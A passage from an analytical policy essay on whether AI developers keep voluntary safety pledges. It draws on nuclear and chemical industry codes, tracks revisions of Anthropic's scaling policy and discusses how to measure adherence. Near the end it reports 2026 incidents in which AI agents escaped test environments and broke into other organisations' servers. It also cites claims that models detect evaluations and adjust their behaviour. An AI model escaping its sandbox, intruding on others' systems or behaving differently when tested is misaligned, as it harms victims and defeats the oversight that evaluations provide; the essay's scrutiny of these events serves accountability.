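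Ferguson has a point. A small group can cooperate more easily, but it can agree on lax rules as easily as on strict ones, and it can write rules that suit large companies better than small ones.

### How did the nuclear operators police one another?

The nuclear operators are the best example of a fairly small industry that enforced a code on its own members. A few dozen utilities ran reactors, and they enforced the code through their institute, INPO. The standard history of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power at all of them.

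INPO sends an inspection team to each plant roughly every two years. The team spends days watching people work, and it includes people from other utilities who know what a badly run control room looks like. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual meeting, INPO's president went through the ratings with the chief executives, so the head of a company with a poorly rated plant was embarrassed in front of the people whose respect he probably valued most. The operators' mutual insurer also required its members to belong to INPO and used the ratings when it set premiums.

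In the game's terms, inspection shortened k, and the ratings and premiums punished one operator without requiring the others to run their own plants less safely.

Peer pressure still failed for years at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly, but the company did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed for changes at the top of the company, and INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the company's leadership. Within months the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The reactors did not restart until 1989.

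This case supports both INPO's critics and its admirers. INPO had known about the problem but could not fix it alone. After the NRC closed the plant, though, the other operators put pressure on senior managers, which a regulator that inspects valves and procedures might not have managed to do. INPO's pressure seems to have worked best when backed by the NRC's power to close a plant.

Federal law also gave nuclear operators a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from an accident exceeds the responsible operator's own insurance, every other operator has to contribute. A 1988 amendment set the maximum contribution at $63 million per reactor for each accident.

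A utility also had little to gain from another utility's mistake, because most utilities sold power in their own territory to customers who could not switch if they disliked its safety record. So operators could lend each other inspectors and discuss their errors without helping a competitor.

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, and their conclusions for AI are encouraging. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use AI firms' expertise and resources to address new risks. They make five recommendations for industry bodies, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators.

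Their evidence is a better guide to what an industry body can do than to what one usually does. They picked two industries in which consortia had been important to improving safety, which ruled out disappointing cases like Responsible Care. Both industries also have a regulator that can stop a company from operating, so we can't tell how much of their success came from having few companies. The causes are hard to separate even within nuclear power. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after Three Mile Island, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and every operator joined INPO, leaving no nonmembers for comparison.

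### Do AI developers share a fate?

To some extent, the leading AI developers face consequences as a group. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government released the recommendations of its review of the OpenAI incident on the same day. If the bill passes, Google and Anthropic will have to meet requirements that OpenAI's agent helped to bring about. TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* also reports that campaign groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, and want all five to stop developing more powerful models.

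However, California sued OpenAI alone in November, partly over the attack on the software company Hugging Face. Anthropic went public at about the same time at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, Hashim and colleagues reported, though its own agents had also broken into other companies' systems. Its listing suggests that investors did not expect the kind of collective ruin that nuclear operators feared after 1979. It doesn't show that Anthropic profited from OpenAI's trouble, since investors had many other reasons to buy.

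Barnett and King measured how chemical accidents moved other firms' share prices, and a similar study of AI developers would be more informative. Now that Anthropic has public shares, researchers can measure whether its share price falls or rises when a rival's model does something alarming. A fall would suggest that the companies share a reputation, while a rise would suggest that investors expect customers to switch to Anthropic.

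AI customers can switch much more easily than electricity customers could. A business that loses confidence in one company's model can often send the same work to another's within days. I therefore expect the effect of an incident on other developers to depend on its size. A leak of user data will probably drive customers to a competitor, while an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people would more likely lead to laws that bind every developer. Since one company's failure would hurt the others mainly when it is catastrophic, that shared risk should support pledges to prevent catastrophes more than pledges about everyday conduct. But catastrophes are rare, and a manager who thinks one unlikely before the next product launch may give the risk very little weight.

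A drawback of a shared reputation is that every company has a reason to keep another's failure quiet, because it would embarrass them all. INPO kept its plant ratings from the public. That probably made operators more candid with its inspectors, and the NRC was there to act for the public. If AI developers adopted the same secrecy without a comparable regulator, the public would have to take a good deal on trust.

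### Would a standards body help?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent inspector for the AI industry. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) says the tests would look for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and that Hassabis wanted the body to start within months, ideally before the end of the year.

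The proposal addresses several of the weaknesses above. With testing before release, rivals would learn of a problem sooner. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, the rules would cover frontier models from any country, with open or closed weights, and could later become compulsory. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, so that no company had to stop alone. Hassabis also wanted independent experts and people from the open-source community on its board (Fortune, 2026), which might make it harder for the largest companies to write the rules for themselves.

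The leading developers disagreed on how much power to give the government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured an international forum led by the United States. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google nevertheless held working-group meetings on a joint standards body from July, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the project in mid-September.

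By the end of that month, the plan no longer had a government overseer. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the three companies intended to go ahead alone and launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a more detailed Chinese account of the same report, 李 writes that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but that it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

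The planned body would support outside testing, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Certification would fill a gap in the White House accord, which leaves each company to choose its own auditor. But the working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself, and it expected Meta and many open-weight developers to be outside the first round of assessments. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the new body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes set up an organisation mainly to respond to public worry.

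A US broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end its business. Fortune notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory body like FINRA. The companies' plan has no such backing, and Stan found no enforcement powers set out for it. A developer could fail an assessment, resign and go on selling its model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the faults testers find.

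No launch had been confirmed by early December 2026. If a body published each member's test results, having only a few developers could help even without penalties, because journalists and customers would have only a handful of names to compare. If it reported only to its members, it would need something like INPO's insurance premiums, or a regulator willing to act on its findings.

Having only a few developers should raise adherence when rivals or the public can spot a breach quickly and the company responsible loses more than it gains. Promises to publish a framework or hire an auditor by a fixed date come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A commitment to pause currently doesn't, because a company can break it without being noticed and may keep the lead it gains. When only a few companies are competing, one that breaks a pause commitment can also put strong pressure on all the others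 to follow.

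## What does keeping a pledge mean when the company can rewrite it?

An AI developer writes its own safety framework, so if it finds a commitment to pause too burdensome, it can change the commitment before breaking it. It can then truthfully claim that it never broke the commitment. A chemical firm in Responsible Care could not do this because the code belonged to the trade association. A member that disliked a rule had to follow it, ignore it or resign.

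### Vague promises and changeable ones

Even a pledge that is never rewritten can be hard to enforce if it is vague. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic decides which levels are acceptable, so someone who thought a model too risky would struggle to prove that the company had broken its promise.

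A clear promise can still be temporary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires amendments to be "proposed by the CEO and RSO, and approved by the Board". The RSO, or Responsible Scaling Officer, is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, but it doesn't need the trust's consent.

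Making promises more precise can lead companies to rewrite them more often. A company has little reason to amend a vague promise, since it can always claim to be keeping it. It can't do that when the promise specifies a number. Anthropic's first policy called for tests of its models every three months, and in 2024 the company found that its latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic (2026) records this and a few other lapses in its public log of changes to the policy. The next version extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but the late round would also have met the new deadline with almost three months to spare.

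### Two scores for the same company

Original-text adherence compares a company's conduct with the pledge as first published, while current-text adherence uses the pledge as it now reads. Suppose a company makes ten promises, later deletes two and softens three, for instance by changing "every model" to "every major model", and then does exactly what the new text requires. It has fully adhered to the current text but not to the original.

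| Promises | Originally made | Kept as first written | In the current text | Kept as now written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Softened | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Deleted | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The company's current-text adherence is 8 out of 8, or 100%, and its original-text adherence is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

The lower figure may not be the fairer one, because some of the original promises may have been mistakes and the company gets no credit for new ones. If it adds four promises and keeps them all, its current-text score becomes 12 out of 12, while its original-text score stays at 5 out of 10. Neither score measures whether the new promises make up for the old ones, because that depends on their content.

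The example also assumes that the company stopped doing what it no longer promised to do. If it continued one of the two practices deleted from the pledge, it would score 6 out of 10 against the original text.

Conditional promises are harder to score. Suppose one of the deleted promises was to pause development under certain conditions, and no model had yet met them. The company neither kept nor broke that promise. Leaving it out of the count gives 5 out of 9, or 56%, so the company would look slightly better for having removed a major promise before anyone could test it. Listing such promises separately as untested would be more informative.

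King and Lenox would have avoided most of these difficulties, because they measured what chemical plants emitted rather than whether firms followed the code. Suppose the invented company used to test its models four times a year, and one of its softened promises now requires only two tests. A researcher who counted tests would see the number halve, regardless of how the company had changed its policy.

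### How Anthropic's policy changed

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions of its own framework in less than three years, five of them since February 2026.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to show how firm the promise appeared. The only exception concerning rivals was for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe.

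Version 2.0 widened that exception in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any other developer, not just a bad actor, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. The company kept the general promise at the front of the policy and put the exception in a footnote, so a casual reader would probably have missed the change.

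Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately well-resourced states. Version 2.2, in May, narrowed the standard for protecting model weights. The earlier standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats Anthropic had to defend against. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the company first activated the protections later that month, so it had relaxed the standard shortly before having to meet it. A score based on the current text would not reveal this.

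Something similar happened in 2026. On February 10, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue the wrong goals. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the duty in version 3.0. However, it had just published a promised report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so outsiders did receive some of the relevant analysis.

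Version 3.0 was the largest revision. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and divided the policy into plans it would carry out regardless of what its competitors did and recommendations for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights moved into the recommendations. The revision made future protections less certain, although it did not lower any already in place, as Williams and Freund emphasise.

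In return, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document:

- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its public models and from some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company decided to go ahead.
- The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, many with target dates. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed a very high threshold and also omits important information. The company says it aims to seek reviews more often than required.

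The later amendments went in more than one direction. Version 3.1 clarified a threshold and stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a section on policy changes since the last report, including changes to the thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research.

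Anthropic still promises to delay in one case. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it may never apply in a close race.

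A company that rewrites a pledge is easier to hold to account if the old wording remains available. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists former goals and the dates the company set them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Anyone can compare the result with the original goal, but Anthropic itself made the comparison between its system and the bug bounty participants.

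Nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The releases would wait until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out the company's voluntary measures alongside proposals for legislation.

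This pause is close to what the old promise would have required, and it doesn't count toward current-text adherence. But under the original policy, outsiders knew in advance that inadequate safeguards were supposed to trigger a pause, whereas now they find out when the chief executive publishes an essay. The pause seems to have done the company little harm with investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. However, investors can accept a six-week delay much more easily than an open-ended one.

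### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

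The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said the company's own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did something similar. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later. The thresholds in Meta's framework, also from February 2025, depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A capability that a rival has already released is hard to call unique, so Meta's obligations could shrink as its competitors advanced, without any change to the text.

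The company announces in advance through these clauses that it may do less, so they are neither vague nor revisions. They are still hard for an outsider to apply, because the company has to judge how good a rival's safeguards are and benefits from judging them to be bad.

It also matters whether a company begins with strong or weak safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had nothing similar. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker ones and adopts stronger ones if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. If two developers both follow the old rule, each begins with strong safeguards, sees the other do the same, and has no reason to lower them. If both follow the new rule, each begins with weaker safeguards and could wait indefinitely for the other to strengthen theirs, even though each would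 be willing to do more if the other did.

A developer that moved first could end the wait. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. But that promise depends on a competitor going first, which Anthropic itself seemed to be offering to do in 2023.

### Was version 3.0 a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the original promises were badly designed. They required whatever protection would keep the risk low, whether or not anyone knew how to provide it. He doesn't believe, for example, that a company can currently secure its models against the most capable states and still develop them quickly. He counts Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards) as a success for the old policy, because that target was ambitious but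 achievable. He thinks unreachable targets mostly distorted the company's planning.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid discovering that a model was dangerous. Crossing a threshold could mean enormous expense or a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that the model fell just short. A company that only has to describe the risk can be more candid. This is a good argument for separating the risk assessment from the penalty, but a company about to list on the stock market has other reasons to play down a risk, which the policy change doesn't remove.

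Anthropic's main justification was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Critics reply that a promise that yields to competition gives no assurance, because companies are most tempted to cut corners when they face competition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom thezvi quotes, said people need to be able to count on a commitment even when the environment is unfavourable. Competition was not a surprise either, since Anthropic already had several rivals in 2023 and wrote an exception about them into the first version of its pledge.

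The company's defenders can point to that exception, and to Anthropic having always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3.0, conceded that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far firmer than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

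The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. thezvi regards the change as a broken promise, but thinks Anthropic was right to announce it openly rather than secretly break its word later. He also doesn't think the company should pause merely because it once said it would. But he rejects the idea that a good reason for breaking a promise undoes the harm of breaking it.

Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that it is wrong to loosen a commitment, because companies will promise only what they are certain to deliver if every retreat brings disgrace. But Anthropic's policy contained no fine, so disgrace was the main deterrent to breaking it. If the public stopped minding when companies loosened their promises, a pledge would mainly restrain a company that already wanted to be restrained. It would be more sensible to keep the presumption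 but let a company overcome it, for example by showing that the old rule had failed and that the new one protects people at least as well. The longer testing interval might meet that standard. The end of the pause commitment is harder to defend this way, because Risk Reports disclose a danger without stopping it.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive on a closer reading. They thought less had been lost than the headlines implied, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause and the exception for rivals had made the promise conditional anyway. They valued the new reports, especially those on models that a company uses only internally. They remained worried that Anthropic was still assessing itself and that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

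Their view is reasonable if the pause commitment was never going to work. Anyone who had relied on it was better off learning this in 2026 than during an emergency, though learning it in 2023 would have been better still.

### Can people keep their pledges and achieve nothing?

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested what happens when people set their own targets. They recruited 371 participants at the National University of Singapore and put them in groups of three. In each round, every participant chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 points per unit unless a disaster wiped out that round's earnings. The chance of disaster for each participant was

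(total production of the group / 100)²

up to a maximum of 100%. Producing more was therefore good for the individual and bad for the group. Purely selfish players would each produce 25.8 units, with a 60% chance of disaster. The group would do best if each produced 19.2, which cuts the chance to 33% and raises a player's expected earnings from about 124 points to 154.

After three ordinary rounds, some groups could make pledges. Each participant proposed a personal limit for the next three rounds, the group voted on the proposals, and each member decided whether to join the agreement. In some groups, members who exceeded their own limit lost 8 points for each extra unit. In others, participants rated one another after every round, and the winner had a tree planted in their name.

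Without penalties or ratings, 85% of participants joined, and they kept their pledges about 90% of the time. Yet average production was 23.6 units, almost the same as the 23.5 in groups that made no pledges. The average pledge limited production to 25.4 units, more than people were producing anyway. Only a third of the pledges were below the participant's own production in the opening rounds.

Penalties raised compliance to about 98% but did not reduce production, because participants could avoid paying by choosing a generous limit or staying out of the agreement. Ratings seem to have made people more cautious about what they promised, with the share of ambitious pledges falling from 33% to 16%. This partly supports Karnofsky's worry about disgrace, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups without penalties or ratings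 did no better at limiting production, so leniency about broken promises was not enough to make pledges useful.

The participants played for about ten Singapore dollars, and no customers, employees or regulators were watching them. AI developers have clearly made some inconvenient promises, since Anthropic needed to withdraw one. The experiment is more useful as a warning that an adherence rate of 90% or even 98% is compatible with a pledge that changes nothing. A company can also end up with such a pledge gradually, by rewriting its policy to lower the limits to fit what it already does.

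### Were the earlier codes really fixed?

Trade associations revised their codes too. The American Chemistry Council's changes to Responsible Care, such as compulsory certification, made the code stricter or made it easier to see who was following it. An association could also have relaxed its code, but a single member that wanted this would have had to persuade a board representing competitors that might already have paid to comply.

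Climate Challenge is the closest of the older codes to today's safety frameworks because each utility had its own agreement. But that agreement was with the Department of Energy, so the utility presumably could not change the terms without asking the department.

Each company only partly controls what the joint AI pledges require of it. Anthropic could delete the pause commitment from its own policy, but not the similar promise in the Seoul commitments, which also apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can make the Seoul promise less demanding by raising one, without changing the Seoul text.

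Rewriting a framework takes some effort. Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and California law now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes. But Anthropic made four further amendments between April and July 2026, whereas the chemical industry took seven years to add a deadline. The industries therefore do differ, though the difference applies more to AI companies' own policies than to the joint pledges.

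### Comparing adherence rates

Members of Responsible Care all had the same code at any given time, so an observer could at least compare them. AI developers each write their own pledges and change them at different times. Suppose one developer makes ten demanding promises and keeps seven, while another makes four easy ones and keeps them all. The second has the higher compliance rate, 100% against 70%, but may well be the more dangerous company. Anyone who grades developers, as the Future of Life Institute does, therefore has to decide how much credit to give for ambition as well as for compliance.

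Adherence rates measured against a pledge's current text will also tend to make AI developers look too good in comparisons with older industries, because a developer can remove a promise it expects to break, which a chemical firm could not do. Measuring against the original text corrects for this but counts every sensible improvement as a failure. Reporting both rates, along with the number of promises not yet tested, would at least show how much of a good score comes from editing.

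Even then, the result could not be compared with the best-known findings on earlier codes, which are about how much companies polluted rather than whether they kept their promises. A fair comparison would need a measure of how safely AI companies behave that doesn't depend on what they have promised, like the one the emissions register provided for chemical plants.

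## Can adherence be judged when the harm to be prevented is rare and hard to measure?

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because members and non-members had to report their emissions to the same register. The most important AI pledges are to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills thousands of people. No such catastrophe has happened, so counting them cannot distinguish a developer that kept its pledge from one that ignored it.

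### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose that every developer has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe in any one year, and that what happens at one firm or in one year has no bearing on the others. A firm-year is one firm operating for one year. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in n firm-years is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%. If p were any higher, such a clean record would be less than 5% likely. Solving for p gives

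p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Firm-years without a catastrophe | Time this takes five firms | Upper bound on the yearly risk per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 years | 18% |
| 50 | 10 years | 5.8% |
| 300 | 60 years | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 600 years | 0.1% |

Three years without an incident at five firms can't rule out a yearly risk of 18% at each of them. The actual risk may be much lower, but the clean record provides almost no evidence of how large it is. American nuclear operators, by contrast, run nearly 100 reactors and accumulate 300 reactor-years in a little over three years.

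Even these bounds are probably too optimistic, because the independence assumption is doubtful. AI developers use similar training methods, hire each other's researchers and face the same attackers, so a flaw that causes a catastrophe at one could easily exist at the others. In the extreme case, where either all five firms have a catastrophe in a given year or none does, three years of data are only three observations, and the bound rises from 18% to 63%. The true bound lies between these figures. The formula is also valid only if p stays constant, but a safe year with 2023's models is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026.

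Comparing firms is harder still. Suppose a developer that keeps its pledge has a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and one that ignores its pledge has a 2% risk. Over three years, the first has a 97% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second a 94% chance, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that a firm had kept its pledge. A catastrophe wouldn't prove that a firm had ignored its pledge either, since a careful firm could have been unlucky.

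### What can outsiders measure instead?

It is easiest to check whether a company ran the test, published the report or hired the auditor by the deadline. If the company promised to take those steps, this measures adherence directly. But companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to keep severe risks below a threshold, and a company can complete every step without doing that, much as a chemical plant could pass verification with a useless accident plan.

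Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, come closer to measuring the danger. Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had designed evaluations to measure "precursors" of catastrophic risks. He thought the best way to approach distant risks might be to practice on more imminent ones. Unlike a count of past disasters, an evaluation can show that a model would be useful to a terrorist before any terrorist has used it.

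An evaluation of a model doesn't measure the probability of a disaster, which also depends on who gets the model and what safeguards surround it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to generalize results much beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that evaluations are getting less accurate as researchers move from single models to groups of models working together.

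The model can also interfere with the measurement. Recent AI models can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, whereas a chemical plant's chimney doesn't emit less because an inspector is present. Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. If so, a company could run every promised test honestly and publish the full results, and the public would still be misled.

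Near misses are the third substitute, and nuclear power made good use of them. A reactor shuts down automatically when its instruments detect a condition outside safe limits. The fuel keeps producing heat afterwards, so every unplanned shutdown requires the cooling systems to work. Engineers can therefore write part of the yearly risk of a meltdown as

unplanned shutdowns per year × chance that cooling fails after a shutdown

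If a nuclear plant shuts down four times a year, and cooling has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing after each shutdown (invented figures), the risk of such a failure is 1 in 25,000 a year. Halving the number of shutdowns would halve that risk. Shutdowns are also common enough to count. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks them per 7,000 hours of operation, about a year's running, and gives a plant extra scrutiny if it has more than three. Operators and regulators also track how often backup equipment is unavailable.

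These indicators can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's indicators hadn't revealed the damage, because corrosion there didn't cause shutdowns. A plant manager could also lower the shutdown count by discouraging staff from shutting down a reactor when they should.

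AI has no indicator whose link to catastrophe is as well understood. The obvious candidate is the number of times a model escapes from a test or attacks a system it shouldn't touch. Estimating risk from that count would require knowing how likely such an incident is to end in disaster, and nobody has a credible estimate. The incidents may also have a different cause from the feared disaster. A model that gains access to the internet because an engineer misconfigured a test is evidence of careless engineering, but many researchers worry most about a model that hides its aims even when engineers are careful.

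### How long did the 2026 incidents stay hidden?

Even if the 2026 incidents are no guide to the risk of a catastrophe, we can use them to estimate how long outsiders take to learn that something has gone wrong. In the repeated game described earlier, k was that delay, and a longer delay made it more tempting to break a pledge.

According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

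Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and reported on 30 July that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations. A set-up error had given the models access to the live internet, although they had been told they were in a closed simulation. According to Anadolu Agency, the faulty tests dated back to April.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found or announced it | Delay before disclosure |
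|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face announced the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 8 days until OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agent and an Australian health website | June 2026 | Australia's prime minister announced it | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review of old test runs | Up to 3 or 4 months |

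The delay was shortest when the victim was a technology company that noticed the attack and spoke up. OpenAI went public only a day after linking the attack to its agents, but it might have taken much longer to make the link if Hugging Face had kept quiet. Anthropic seems to have disclosed its incidents soon after finding them, but it went looking only after OpenAI's announcement, so its delay was mostly a failure to notice them. In the Australian case, the dates alone don't show whether OpenAI found the break-in late or reported it late.

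A company that hides what it knows may be breaking a promise to share information about risks, but such a promise won't help if the company doesn't know about the risks itself.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and a prosecutor may overcount. But if even half of the incidents are real, the public had heard of only a small fraction of them before the lawsuit.

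These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking developers. Anthropic's review found three affected organisations in 141,000 runs, or about one per 47,000, but there is no comparable rate for OpenAI's 80 alleged incidents. A developer that runs more tests, monitors them better or defines an incident more broadly will report more incidents even if it is no more dangerous. Small counts also vary by chance. If two developers had the same underlying rate and reported 30 incidents between them, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about one time in ten.

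Comparisons between companies' incident reports would be more meaningful if the companies shared a definition of an incident and reported how many tests they ran. But a company that faithfully reports its incidents would still appear worse than one that doesn't check for them, at least until someone else can search the same records.

### What have the embedded evaluators been able to check?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators check their adherence. Amodei's essay of 12 September, quoted by Rubio-Licht, called for evaluators with "employee-like access" who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. An embedded evaluator could see whether a company had run a test properly, as well as whether it had published a result. Such an evaluator would be close to the informed outsider that King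 and Lenox thought a voluntary code needed.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner within a week. The two companies each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, though it admitted that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). The two companies were already business partners. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing this kind of tie, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

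Anthropic then announced a more independent arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and takes no payment from the companies for this work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

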